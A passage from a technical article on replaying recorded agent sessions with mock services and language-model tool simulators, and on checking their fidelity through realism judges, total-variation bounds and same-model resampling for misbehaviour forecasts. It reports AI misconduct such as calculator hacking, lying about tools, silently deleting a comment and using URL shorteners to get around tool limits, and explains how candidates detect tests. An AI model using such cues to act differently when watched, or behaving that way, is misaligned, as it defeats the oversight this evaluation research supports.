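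The method of recovering the state also made the test easier than a replay, because each interaction started from data chosen to fit it. In a replay, the evaluator can work backwards in the same way from the recorded calls, so the mock tracker would contain issue 412 with the title and status that call 4 returned. But the candidate's new calls have no recorded responses, so they run on data the evaluator inferred or invented. The 94% doesn't cover errors in those data.

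MCP-Persona grades tasks that change something by checking the changes in the app's stored data, so its graders don't have to rely on the agent's account of its work. A safety evaluator could do the same by comparing a mock tracker's data before and after a session. This would reveal, for example, that the candidate had deleted a comment without mentioning it in its final message.

### Reading from the live service

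The most authentic data for a mock are on the real service. Williams and colleagues therefore gave their tool simulator read-only access to network services, as one of several aids for working out what a call would have returned. Only the simulator reads from the services, and the candidate receives only the simulator's output. Evaluators could instead let the candidate read from the real service directly and redirect only its writes to a mock.

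Unlike a frozen copy, live reads can answer requests that nobody foresaw. If the candidate asks for issue 411, it gets the real issue, so the format, the length and the way colleagues write are all genuine.

However, the data comes from a later date than the recorded session. By the time of the replay, somebody may have closed issue 412 with a comment that names the faulty line. The candidate would then read the solution to a bug that, according to its conversation, appeared this morning. Such mismatches can also show the candidate that it is being tested. Some services keep enough history for the evaluator to restore the earlier data. Git can return the code as it stood at any earlier commit, and an issue tracker usually stores the time of every comment, so a filter can remove the later ones. The filter can't restore a comment that somebody has since deleted, and many services overwrite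 old data without keeping a history.

Live reads don't include the candidate's own writes. If the candidate comments on issue 412, the comment goes to the mock, and the next read from the real tracker returns the thread without it. The evaluator can fix this by applying the candidate's stored writes to every live response before returning it. This is simple for a single thread but harder for search results, counts and sorted lists, where the mock has to work out how one new comment would change the whole response.

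Privacy is another reason to prefer a frozen copy. A recording contains what the first agent received, and the developer can remove names and secrets from it before the test. With live access, an untested model can open any record the account permits, including messages written long after the session by people who never used the agent. Those messages then enter a test transcript that graders and researchers may read.

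Read-only access can also cause harm. Even if the test blocks everything except read requests, the candidate can still open a link that cancels a subscription, since some sites carry out an action as soon as a page loads. The candidate can also send data out in a web address, for example by putting an access token into a search query. Blocking particular addresses may not be enough. According to The Tribune, Anthropic found that its models had used URL-shortening services to get around the limits of their internet tools. Effective protection comes from using an account that lacks permission to change anything, together with a short list of services that the test may contact.

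For most replays, a reasonable compromise is to have the evaluator's own program copy the relevant project from the tracker soon after the original session, remove private details and load the rest into a mock. The candidate then gets real data from nearly the right date, and its writes appear in later reads. The mock can store a new comment from the candidate, but a believable reply from a colleague usually has to come from a person or a language model.

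## Language models that write the tool outputs

A mock service can answer only the calls its author planned for. If the candidate asks the mock issue tracker who edited issue 412, and nobody implemented that query, the candidate gets an error the real tracker would not have returned. A tool simulator can respond to any call, because a language model writes the output. It can also write a colleague's reply to a comment, which ordinary code can't do convincingly. However, its mistakes often look like normal outputs.

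### What the simulator reads and remembers

When the candidate calls a tool, the harness (the software around the candidate that supplies its system prompt and tool definitions) sends the call to the simulator, usually with a description of the tool and the session so far. The simulator writes an output, and the harness returns it to the candidate in place of the real tool's output. If the candidate tries to delete a shared folder, the simulator writes what the delete command would have printed, and the real folder is not deleted.

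The simulator's outputs also have to reflect what the candidate has changed. If the candidate closes issue 412 and lists the open issues twenty calls later, the list has to leave out issue 412. Unlike a mock service, a simulator has no stored data unless the evaluator provides some.

In the simplest design, the simulator reads the history h and the new call a, and predicts the output directly:

ô ~ Pr(o | h, a)

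It then has to work out the current state from the transcript every time it answers. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep an explicit record of the state. In the version that Liu and colleagues study, the simulator receives the state s, the call a and the tool's source code c. It returns a predicted output ô and a list of changes Δ̂, and ordinary code applies the list to the record:

(ô, Δ̂) = f(s, a, c)

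ŝ′ = Apply(s, Δ̂)

Once a change is in the record, later calls can rely on it. But if the simulator leaves a change off the list, the record will be wrong from then on.

Neither design supplies facts that the evaluator doesn't have. If the candidate opens issue 411, which isn't in the log, the simulator has to invent it and keep it consistent for the rest of the session. Two replays may also produce different versions of the issue, which adds noise to comparisons between candidate models.

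### From ToolEmu to replayed sessions

The approach goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2024). They had a language model write the tools' outputs so that they could look for risky behaviour in agents without building a working copy of every tool. Automated audits that put a model in invented scenarios also use simulators this way.

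An invented scenario is easier to simulate than a recorded session. If the scenario has no real issue tracker behind it, the simulator can return any plausible list of issues. In a replay, the prefix already contains facts about the real tracker, and a plausible list can contradict them.

Much of the later work has aimed at training agents. Liu and colleagues describe two examples. Simia (2025) uses reasoning models to write tool outputs for agents in training. EnvScaler (2026) automatically generates whole environments as programs, so ordinary code answers the agent's calls, much as in MCP-Persona. Liu and colleagues say neither project compared how accurately different models simulate tools.

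OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, describes a simulator for replaying coding sessions. Williams and colleagues later described a version with more aids and tested how much the aids helped.

### Four aids for the simulator

Williams and colleagues replayed coding sessions of OpenAI's own employees. They gave the simulator four sources of information in addition to the call itself.

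The original trajectory contains the real output of every call the earlier model made. If the candidate repeats a call, the simulator can copy the recorded output, and if the call is only similar, it can adapt that output. Unlike the lookup systems described earlier, the simulator can also allow for a recorded output being out of date. When the candidate upgrades the date library and reruns the test, the simulator can infer that the old failure report may no longer apply, but it still has to obtain or predict the new result.

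The trajectory also preserves failures, such as a brief service outage, which matter because they can provoke misbehaviour. Without the trajectory, nothing would prompt the simulator to produce that failure at that moment. Williams and colleagues note that the trajectory helps less when the candidate takes a substantially different path. It could also leak information, because a simulator that has been given the end of the original session might mention the cause of the bug too early.

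A container holds the project's code at the right commit, along with any untracked files from that time. If a command needs neither the network nor other outside state, the simulator can run it there and return the real result. The container also keeps file edits, so the simulator has much less state to track. But it contains only what the evaluator restored, which may not include the installed packages.

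A database of calls and responses from other conversations shows what each tool's output usually looks like. This helps most with unfamiliar internal tools, such as a company's deployment tool, where the simulator would otherwise have to guess whether the output is a table, a line of text or structured data. However, the database contains nothing about the current session, and the simulator might copy a user name or build number from another project.

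Finally, the simulator has read-only access to network services, so it can look up what a call would probably have returned. If the candidate opens issue 411, this is the only aid likely to give the simulator the real issue. The simulator still has to correct live data for later changes and for the candidate's own comments. A program can make these corrections more reliably for a single thread, but the simulator can also attempt them for pages that nobody wrote a rule for.

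### The billing session with a simulator

The table shows how a simulator with all four aids could answer if the candidate makes the same six calls as the original agent.

| Call | Source of the output | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the configuration file | The container | The file may be missing if it was outside the saved project |
| 2. Runs the failing test | The container | The test may pass because of a wrong date or library version |
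| 3. Looks up the library's documentation | The recorded page | For any other page, the live site may describe a newer version |
| 4. Queries the issue tracker | The recorded result | For any other query, live data may include a later comment that explains the bug |
| 5. Installs a newer date library | A real installation in the container, or a message that the simulator writes | A written message leaves the old library on disk |
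| 6. Commits and pushes | The container for the commit, and the simulator for the push | The new branch doesn't exist on the real server |

Calls 5 and 6 are the hardest because they involve both real and simulated state. Suppose the simulator can read web pages but can't download packages. It answers call 5 with the usual message that the installation succeeded. The candidate then reruns the test, which is a local command, so the container runs it with the old library and it fails exactly as before. Both outputs look normal, but together they give the candidate false evidence that the upgrade didn't fix the bug. If the candidate prints the library's version, it will see the old number right after being told that the upgrade succeeded.

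In this case, a simulator without a container might have done better, because it would have read the installation message before writing the test result. An evaluator who uses a container therefore has to make sure that every call that should change the container does. For call 5, that means installing the package from a saved copy.

Call 6 has a similar problem. The simulator reports that the push succeeded, but a later request for the list of branches goes to the real server, which doesn't have the new branch. The simulator has to keep track of the branch and add it to the list. If the evaluator sets up a local folder as the remote repository, as described in the previous section, real Git can handle the push and the simulator only has to imitate the website around the repository.

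### The experiment with internal Codex sessions

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 internal Codex trajectories, sampled uniformly from the sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. The results therefore don't cover sessions without that state, where a simulator would have to infer more of the environment.

GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions and also served as the tool simulator, while GPT-5.5 was the candidate. To measure realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 read the shared prefix and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the simulated continuation.

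AI agents improved the prompts over eight rounds, alternating between making the simulator more convincing and making the judge better at detecting it. Tuning the simulator against a fixed judge might have corrected only the faults that this judge noticed. Alternating reduces that risk, but the simulator and the judge used the same underlying model, so they could still miss the same faults.

Without the aids, the realism win rate was 11.6%, meaning the judge identified the real continuation in almost nine out of ten pairs. With all four aids, the rate was 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The judge could no longer tell the continuations apart, but the outputs could still have been incorrect.

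Each aid that Williams and colleagues tested separately seemed to raise the win rate, and the gains seemed to add up. The earlier simulator in the GPT-5.5 system card had only the code and the original trajectory. OpenAI reports that the judge picked the original in 52.5% of pairs, so the simulated version won 47.5%. If the two experiments are comparable, those two aids account for most of the improvement. That would make sense for coding sessions, where many calls read files or run local commands. But the prompts and samples may have differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

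The result also depends on the judge. The GPT-5.6 system card describes a simulator with the same four aids but with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The simulated version won 42% of the time. The candidate model had also changed, so the stronger judge may not explain the whole drop.

### Predicting outputs and state changes in EnvSimBench

A judge that compares transcripts can't tell whether the simulator has kept track of the environment's state, so EnvSimBench tests this directly. Liu and colleagues took 400 tool calls from 167 small program-based environments, such as a fund management system and a login service. The model being tested receives the call, the tool's source code and the complete state before the call, and has to predict the output and every change to the state. The correct answers come from running the code.

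They score the two predictions separately. Feedback Match is the share of outputs that match the real ones character for character. Config Match is the share of cases in which applying the predicted changes gives exactly the right new state. They turned off extended reasoning and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The table includes GPT-5.4's results separately because OpenAI used it as its simulator.

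| Recorded changes to the state | Calls | Correct state, all seven models | Correct state, GPT-5.4 | Correct output, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (including failed calls) | 100 | 99–100% | 100% | 71% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 22–50% | 40% | 80% |
| 3–6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% | 17.5% | 75% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% | 26% | 74% |

The models almost always recognised when a call changed nothing, but were much worse at listing the changes when a call did change something. In a larger follow-up with 100 calls for each number of changes, they got the state right in 53% to 81% of cases with one change, 22% to 39% with two, and 1% to 6% with five. Turning on reasoning in the original benchmark helped little, and the models still got only 19% to 25% of the state-changing calls right.

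The difficulty of a call depends on how varied its changes are as well as how many it makes. Several models did better on calls with 7 to 12 changes than on calls with 3 to 6, because some of the larger calls repeat one simple change. For example, blocking ten consecutive days in a rental calendar makes ten nearly identical changes. Checking a one-time password makes only five, but they include marking the code as used, recording the time and updating the session. Six of the seven models wrote exactly the right output for the password check, but none got the whole state right.

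Some of these errors wouldn't matter in a replay. In the password example, Qwen3.5 found all five changes but wrote a time that was about 34 seconds off. No model can know exactly when the program will run, so the benchmark is too strict here. Among calls with at least three changes, 28% of GPT-5.4's failures involved a value that depends on when the call runs. Even if those answers had no other errors, accepting them would raise GPT-5.4's accuracy on these calls from 19% to only about 42%.

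Training a model specifically for simulation helps somewhat. Liu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples. It got the state right in 45.3% of calls, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models, but in only 2% of calls with five state changes.

A replay is harder than this benchmark in some ways, because the evaluator usually has neither the source code of a commercial issue tracker nor a complete copy of its data. It is easier in others, because the simulator only has to get right the parts of the state that the candidate later reads, and a container can handle local commands. These advantages help explain how GPT-5.4 could do poorly on EnvSimBench and still produce convincing coding sessions for OpenAI, since many of the outputs in those sessions probably came from real commands or from the original log.

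### How small errors build up

EnvSimBench supplies the correct state before every call, so a mistake in one call can't affect the next. In a replay, the simulator has to continue from its own earlier answers.

A simple calculation shows why this matters more in long sessions. Suppose a session has n calls, and a share w of them change the state. The simulator gets each change wrong with probability e, and each later read depends on any given earlier change with probability q. There are about w(1 − w)n²/2 pairs of a change and a later read, so the expected number of reads that a wrong change affects is roughly

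e × q × w(1 − w)n²/2

counting a read twice if two wrong changes affect it. With w = 0.25 and e = q = 0.1, a session of 46 calls has about two such cases. A session of 92 calls has about eight. Doubling the length of the session quadruples the number, because every mistake stays in the state and there are more later calls that can run into it. By contrast, a formatting mistake that affects only one output becomes twice as common when the session is twice as long. These values are only illustrative, but an error rate of 10% per change is optimistic compared with the EnvSimBench results.

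The simulator can also make an error worse by keeping later outputs consistent with it. For example, it might report three open issues when there should be two. When the candidate requests the list, the simulator invents a third issue to match its earlier answer. The candidate may then make ten calls investigating an issue that never existed. The transcript looks consistent, so a judge may not notice the error.

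A model can also write the correct output but get the state wrong. Among EnvSimBench calls with at least three changes, four of the seven models wrote exactly the right output in at least half of the cases where they got the state wrong. In a replay, such an error might not show until many calls later, when the candidate reads a record and finds its own change missing.

If the simulator forgets the candidate's changes, the candidate may become suspicious. A reply in the online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues says that models tend to mention evaluations when a tool fails or when somebody has edited a file since they last looked at it. This seems to happen in real sessions too, but a simulator that forgets changes will cause such surprises more often than real use does.

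Keeping an explicit record of the environment's state reduces the simulator's errors, because the simulator doesn't have to reconstruct everything from the transcript. Shorter simulations help too. An evaluator could also use ordinary code to check simple facts after each call, for example that a deleted record no longer appears in any list.

### Typical faults

The most common error in Liu and colleagues' analysis is failing to add a new record. Among calls with at least three changes, when a call should have added something to the state and a model got the state wrong, the model left out the addition in 68% to 79% of cases. These additions are often side effects that don't appear in the output. In one example, returning a piece of equipment also creates a log entry. Most of the models updated parts of the equipment's record but left out the log entry. A safety evaluator would also miss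 such an entry, even though the candidate may try to read or delete a log of who did what.

Simulators also invent information. DeepSeek-V3.2 received a request to analyse one stock, Toyota, but reported analysing two and included a complete, internally consistent analysis of Sony. In the equipment example, four models independently gave the item the same plausible but wrong status, which appeared nowhere in the code.

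Invented errors are particularly harmful in a safety test because, like the false errors from a failed lookup, they could provoke misbehaviour that the real tool's replies would not. Four models rejected a call that submitted three valid wildlife observations. Three of them treated latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid, and the fourth, DeepSeek-V3.2, treated the observations as duplicates from the same minute, though they were more than eleven days apart.

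The simulator can also make the opposite mistake and supply things that the real machine lacks. If the candidate guesses that a file of access tokens exists, the simulator may well create one containing a realistic token. The candidate then has a chance to misuse a token that it would not have had on the real machine. EnvSimBench provides little direct evidence about this, because the model is given source code that specifies when a call should fail. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 once reported that a workout had been scheduled when the real call had failed.

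Training can make this fault much worse. Liu and colleagues trained one version of their small model only on calls that changed something. When they tested it on failed calls and on calls that changed nothing, it got every output wrong and tended to write success messages instead. An evaluator who gives the simulator a database of past calls should therefore check that the database includes failed calls in roughly the proportion found in real use.

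Finally, a simulator may write outputs in its own format. On failed calls, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the real output only 15% of the time, even though it always got the state right. It usually returned the error message as plain text, without the tool's structured wrapper. A candidate that has seen the wrapper in the prefix might notice the difference. A simulator may also leave out the clutter in real outputs, such as warnings and progress messages. Examples from the original session and the database should make both problems less common.

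### Running real code where possible

Liu and colleagues conclude that predicting state changes is closer to running a program than to modelling language. If so, it makes sense to run the program. Running a real test suite avoids lost edits and made-up passing results, and it takes less compute than having a large model process the session again for every call. OpenAI seems to agree to some extent, since the GPT-5.5 system card describes the simulator as a way to produce tool responses that depend on information outside the codebase.

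If the evaluator has already restored a container, the harness could send local commands straight to it and return the output unchanged. This avoids the risk that the simulator misreads or shortens a long output, or guesses a result when it could have run the command. Shell commands are again difficult to handle, because a single command can both edit a file and contact a server.

But a real output isn't always the right one. If the container has the wrong version of the date library, call 2 will run real code and the test will pass, although it failed in the original session. As long as the candidate has made only the recorded calls, the recorded output is more reliable. An evaluator who sees the mismatch also knows to fix the container before the candidate makes calls that the log doesn't contain.

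For remote services, a mock with its own data tracks changes better than a simulator does, but somebody has to build and check it. That work is worthwhile for services that appear in many sessions, such as Git hosting and issue trackers. A company's agents may also use hundreds of small internal tools, each in only a few sessions. Building a mock for every one would take too much work, so a simulator is often the only practical choice for these tools.

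With any combination, the evaluator should record which outputs the simulator wrote, for the same reason that it should mark the inferred text in a rebuilt file.

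## Measuring fidelity and its effect on estimated misbehaviour rates

An evaluator with a restored container, a few mock services and a tool simulator can answer almost any call the candidate makes. It is harder to tell whether the answers are good enough, partly because "fidelity" can mean three different things.

| Question | Measure | What a good result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tool outputs match? | Replay score | Wrong outputs for calls that the log doesn't contain |
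| Can a judge tell the test sessions from real ones? | Realism win rate | Differences that the judge overlooks |
| Does the model behave as it would in production? | Same-model resampling | Faults that appear only with a different model, and sessions that nobody could rebuild |

Different measures of fidelity can disagree. The rebuilt machine with the wrong database name had a replay score of 0.99, and a judge who didn't know the real name would probably find the wrong one plausible, but the candidate might behave differently on that machine than in production.

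Comparing behaviour is the most direct check, since a safety test is supposed to predict behaviour. It also needs the most sessions, because misbehaviour is rare, so evaluators often start with a judge.

### Paired comparisons

The realism win rate, used in OpenAI's coding experiment, is the share of paired comparisons in which a judge mistakes the test transcript for the real one. Guessing gives 50% on average. A rate well below or well above 50% suggests that the judge can tell the two groups apart, though in the second case it mislabels them.

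The result depends on what the two transcripts have in common. When Williams and colleagues got 49.5%, both transcripts continued from the same prefix, so the judge had to base its decision on the part that the test environment had affected.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, kept only the task, taking the first user message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions. Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents the surroundings for another, then re-created what followed. The model that had worked in each re-creation also judged it against the original session. Even with the best single technique for making the audits more realistic, the re-creations won less than 20% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Petri probably did worse than OpenAI's simulator largely because it had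 to invent the files and outputs, whereas OpenAI's simulator had the original trajectory and the project's code to work from.

Comparing a test session with unrelated real sessions is a weaker test, because differences in topic can distract the judge. For Opus 4.7, the unmodified re-creations won 15% of comparisons with the original session for the same task, but 21.8% when each was compared with all 50 real sessions.

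### What a judge at chance proves

Let P be the probability distribution of real transcripts and Q that of test transcripts. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all transcripts x

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no transcript in common. Now suppose a classifier receives a single transcript, which is equally likely to be real or from a test. The best it can do is choose whichever source produces that transcript more often. It is then right with probability

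½ × Σ max(P(x), Q(x)) = ½ + TV/2

With a distance of 0.2, for example, the best possible classifier is right 60% of the time.

A judge's accuracy gives only a lower bound on the total variation (TV) distance, because the judge may be much worse than the best possible one. If it is right with probability a, TV is at least 2a − 1. For a judge at chance, a = ½ and the bound is 0, which holds for any two distributions. Suppose real access tokens end in a valid checksum and simulated ones never do. A judge that doesn't compute checksums can be at chance even though the TV distance is 1, and a candidate that runs a validation script could tell the difference every time.

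In a less extreme example, OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify single chat conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, so it was no better than guessing at telling the two groups apart. Yet in the same study, one forecast made from simulated conversations was too low by a factor of 21.

Such an error is possible even at a very small distance. If the same model runs in both environments, the rate of any behaviour can differ by at most TV. But a distance of 0.01 allows a difference of 1,000 cases per 100,000 sessions, and many of the behaviours that developers track occur in fewer than 100 of every 100,000. At that distance, the best possible classifier identifies the environment correctly 50.5% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 38,000 judgments to reduce the 95% margin of error to half a percentage point.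 A realism test can therefore reveal a bad environment, but it can't show that the rate of a rare behaviour is right.

### How weak evidence adds up

A judge may also see less of a session than the candidate does. Each tool output changes the odds that the session is a test, and statisticians measure the change in the logarithm of those odds in nats. Suppose an output from the test environment adds 0.02 nats on average, multiplying the odds by about 1.02. The best classifier would then be right at most 55% of the time if it saw only one such output.

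Evidence from independent calls adds up, so 200 calls give

200 × 0.02 = 4 nats, and e⁴ ≈ 55

A reader who starts with even odds and uses all the evidence would typically end at about 55 to 1 in favour of a test. Sessions vary, and even the best classifier would misjudge about 8% of them. After 46 calls, about the average in the GitHub logs described earlier, the evidence totals only 0.92 nats, or odds of 2.5 to 1.

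In practice, calls aren't independent. If a simulator always leaves out the same warning message, the tenth omission gives a judge little evidence beyond the first nine. A forgotten edit can have the opposite effect, because that one error may contradict many later outputs. In either case, a win rate from short sessions can be too optimistic for long ones. Ahlqvist and colleagues cut each re-created session and its original before the second user message. For their other comparisons with Claude Code sessions, they left out real transcripts of more than 70,000 tokens so that Haiku 4.5 could also serve as a judge. An evaluator should therefore report the win rate separately for short and long sessions, using a judge that can read the whole transcript.

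### Judges favour the second transcript

In experiments in March and April 2026, Menon, working with Santiago Aranguri in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, found that the order in which a model is given two transcripts affects its verdict. Two Claude models compared each of ten Petri transcripts about shutdown resistance and scheming with ten real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. The models compared each pair in both orders, and also rated every transcript separately for realism from 0 to 10.

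| Judge | Rise in win rate when the test transcript comes second | Win rate averaged over both orders | Win rate predicted from separate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30–43 percentage points | 28–45% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7–9 percentage points | 4.4–7% | 0% |

In one case, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that a transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it appeared first, but took it for genuine research work when it appeared second.

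Menon recommends balancing the order of the transcripts, which stops an evaluator from raising the score by always showing the test transcript second. But a judge that ignored the content and always chose the second transcript would still have a balanced win rate of exactly 50%, the same as for a perfect reconstruction. An evaluator should therefore show each pair in both orders and report how often the judge picks a different transcript when the order is swapped.

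The last column of the table shows how much a win rate can overstate a test's realism. No test transcript had a higher average rating than any real one, so based on the separate ratings, the test transcripts would never win a pairwise comparison. An ideal judge could do at least as well with a pair as with a single transcript, because it could ignore the other one. These judges did worse with pairs, so the pairwise results understated what they could detect. However, the sample was small, and the real conversations were ordinary chats while the test ones were staged coding sessions, which made them easy to tell apart using separate ratings.

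The judge in OpenAI's coding experiment usually found the real continuation when the simulator had no aids, so it wasn't choosing by position alone. Position may have mattered more once the simulator improved and the real and simulated continuations differed less in content.

Ahlqvist and colleagues gave their judges transcripts in a structured data format, and the win rates changed when they moved the system prompt from after the conversation to before it. Using a different judge model also changed the win rates, and sometimes changed which of two techniques looked better, although both still beat the unmodified audits.

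A weak judge tends to overestimate fidelity. When each model judged re-creations of its own sessions against all 50 real ones, the unmodified re-creations won 46.9% of comparisons for Haiku 4.5 and 14.1% for Opus 4.8. The models also wrote different transcripts, so differences in judging ability may not explain the whole gap, but an evaluator who used only Haiku 4.5 might have concluded that the audits were nearly perfect.

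The win rate doesn't always rank reconstructions consistently, either. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the tested model inside the real Claude Code harness. Averaged over five set-ups with Opus 4.7, this version won 13.6% of comparisons with the original sessions, slightly less than the 15.8% for plain Petri, but it won 59.2% of direct comparisons with plain Petri. So the choice between two reconstructions could depend on whether the judge compares them with each other or with a real session.

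### Giving the judge real sessions on both sides

A real session doesn't necessarily win half of its comparisons with other real sessions, since some sessions look less typical than others. The evaluator can measure how often real sessions win by giving the judge real transcripts in place of the test ones.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, checked the realism of a method that starts from real coding sessions. They cut each session between turns, and an auditor model then wrote the user's messages and the tool outputs while the tested model continued the work. They made 90 continuations of ten sessions and compared each continuation with 30 other real sessions. Ten of those 30 contained known misbehaviour, so that the judge couldn't identify a test by bad behaviour alone.

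The continuations had a win rate of 0.42, but this is not evidence of a fault in the simulation, because the ten original sessions scored 0.43 against the same 30. The difference was −0.012 (95% confidence interval −0.040 to +0.015), and it hardly changed when Lim and Neo cut both versions to the same length. Audits that Petri invented from scratch scored 0.29, so the judge could detect a less realistic test.

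The small difference is weaker evidence that the simulated tool outputs were realistic than it appears. The judge read the real prefix as well as the continuation, which had at most three exchanges between the auditor and the tested model. Lim and Neo found that 92% of the variation in win rate was between sessions, and concluded that a continuation's realism comes from its prefix. A poor continuation of a long, convincing session might therefore still score well. The judge and the auditor were also the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the judge may have missed faults that it would have produced itself.

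### Same-model resampling

The most direct way to check the test environment is to see whether a model whose real behaviour is known behaves the same way there. In same-model resampling, a developer regenerates a deployed model's own responses in the test environment and compares the misbehaviour rates with those in production. Both sets of rates come from the same model and the same source of prefixes, so any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the environment, which includes the system prompt and the sampling software as well as the tools.

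Williams and colleagues used the method to find out why their chat forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong. The forecast was the rate for GPT-5.4 continuing GPT-5.2's conversations, 5.4 → 5.2 in the earlier notation. After release, they could also have GPT-5.4 continue its own users' conversations, 5.4 → 5.4. If r is the rate of some behaviour, the forecast error splits into two factors:

r(production) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(production) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

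The first factor on the right is the environment error. The second is the prefix error, which arises because people used GPT-5.4 somewhat differently from GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues report each error as the larger rate divided by the smaller, so an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor count equally.

The two errors can cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the older prefixes double it, the forecast will be exactly right. For assistance with violent wrongdoing, the forecast and the observed rate were both 15.9 per 100,000 responses, but this doesn't prove the environment was accurate.

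Imperfect fidelity in the rebuilt environment caused most of the largest errors in estimated misbehaviour rates. With perfect fidelity, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software but can't know before release how people will use the new model.

It may also be possible to reduce the prefix error. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, so Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of the week-to-week variation. The researchers also tried prefixes from WildChat conversations of 2023 and 2024. The mean error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a fairly modest increase given that those conversations were with much earlier models.

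### The calculator hacking forecast

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, the browser misuse that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The table compares that forecast with four others. All rates are per 100,000 responses, and the last column shows the error from assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would stay the same.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 observed | Forecast error | Error if no change assumed |
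|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |

The calculator hacking forecast was about 85% below GPT-5.2's observed rate, but the actual rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's. In 700,000 responses, the forecast rate would give about 12 cases and the actual rate about 246.

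Chance can't explain a gap this large. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three extends to about nine, or 4.4 per 100,000, which is still an eighth of the observed rate.

The same-model comparison suggested that the environment was the main source of this error. Williams and colleagues suspect that their fidelity errors arose mainly because they sampled through a different pipeline from the one that served production traffic, which they have since corrected. Such a mismatch could easily affect calculator hacking, because the model can misuse the browser tool only if the test offers it in a similar way. But the forecast for lying about tools was almost exactly right, so the mismatch didn't affect all tool-related behaviour equally.

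A realism judge would probably not have caught the problem, which was that one kind of response appeared too rarely. A response in which the model works out a sum without the browser looks normal, so an evaluator can see the problem only by counting responses over many sessions.

Environment error also limits when a simulation is worth running. Across all 20 categories, the simulation scored no better on average than the no-change forecast. It was closer than the forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the observed rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate had changed by less. A simulation can't reliably detect a real change of a tenth if errors in its environment shift the rate by a third.

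Williams and colleagues' forecasts improved somewhat on average, by their scoring rule, after they made the pipeline's environment more realistic. They registered the first set in March 2026 and the second in April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. However, both sets came before later corrections to the comparison data.

A developer can look for environment errors before release by running the check on the previous model. Before forecasting GPT-5.4's behaviour, for example, it could have GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations and compare the result with GPT-5.2's production traffic. If the test produced a tenth of the real rate of calculator hacking, the developer would know that something was wrong. Finding and fixing the fault would be safer than multiplying GPT-5.4's forecast by ten, because the fault could affect the two models differently.

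### The same check on coding agents

Williams and colleagues also applied same-model resampling to internal Codex sessions by having GPT-5.4 continue sessions it had originally run, with the tool simulator in place of the real tools. According to OpenAI, the misalignment rates were "just about, within error bars" of those in real traffic. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned in most categories when it continued the same kind of sessions.

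This is better evidence than the 49.5% win rate, because it concerns the quantity that the developer wants to forecast. Its strength depends on the number of cases. If both samples have 120,000 sessions, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would appear about 12 times in each, and the evaluator could reliably detect only differences of more than about a factor of two. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 sessions, the evaluator could detect a difference of roughly 25%. Very rare behaviours may not appear at all, and OpenAI doesn't expect its approach to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

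Grading errors can also make two environments look more alike than they are. Suppose the true rates are 10 and 40 per 100,000 sessions, but the grader wrongly flags 100 harmless sessions per 100,000 in each environment. The measured rates are then about 110 and 140, so a fourfold difference looks like a factor of 1.3. Human checks of the flagged sessions are therefore especially important for rare behaviours.

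A more basic problem is that the environment is easiest to simulate for the model that produced the original session. The tool simulator had the original trajectory, which helps most when the new run makes similar calls. In Gonuguntla's experiments, a model continuing its own session followed the recorded actions for much longer than a different model did. The simulator therefore probably had real outputs for more of GPT-5.4's calls and had to invent more of the outputs for GPT-5.5. The environment could pass the check with GPT-5.4 and still be noticeably worse for GPT-5.5.

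A developer can test this with two models it has already released, by having the newer one continue the older one's sessions and comparing the results with the newer one's production traffic. Any difference will also include the prefix error, but the comparison tests the simulator with a model that departs from the log, as a candidate model would.

### Sessions that nobody could rebuild

All these checks cover only the sessions that the evaluator managed to replay. If a share f of sessions can be rebuilt, with a misbehaviour rate of r₁, and the rest have a rate of r₂, the overall rate is

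r = f × r₁ + (1 − f) × r₂

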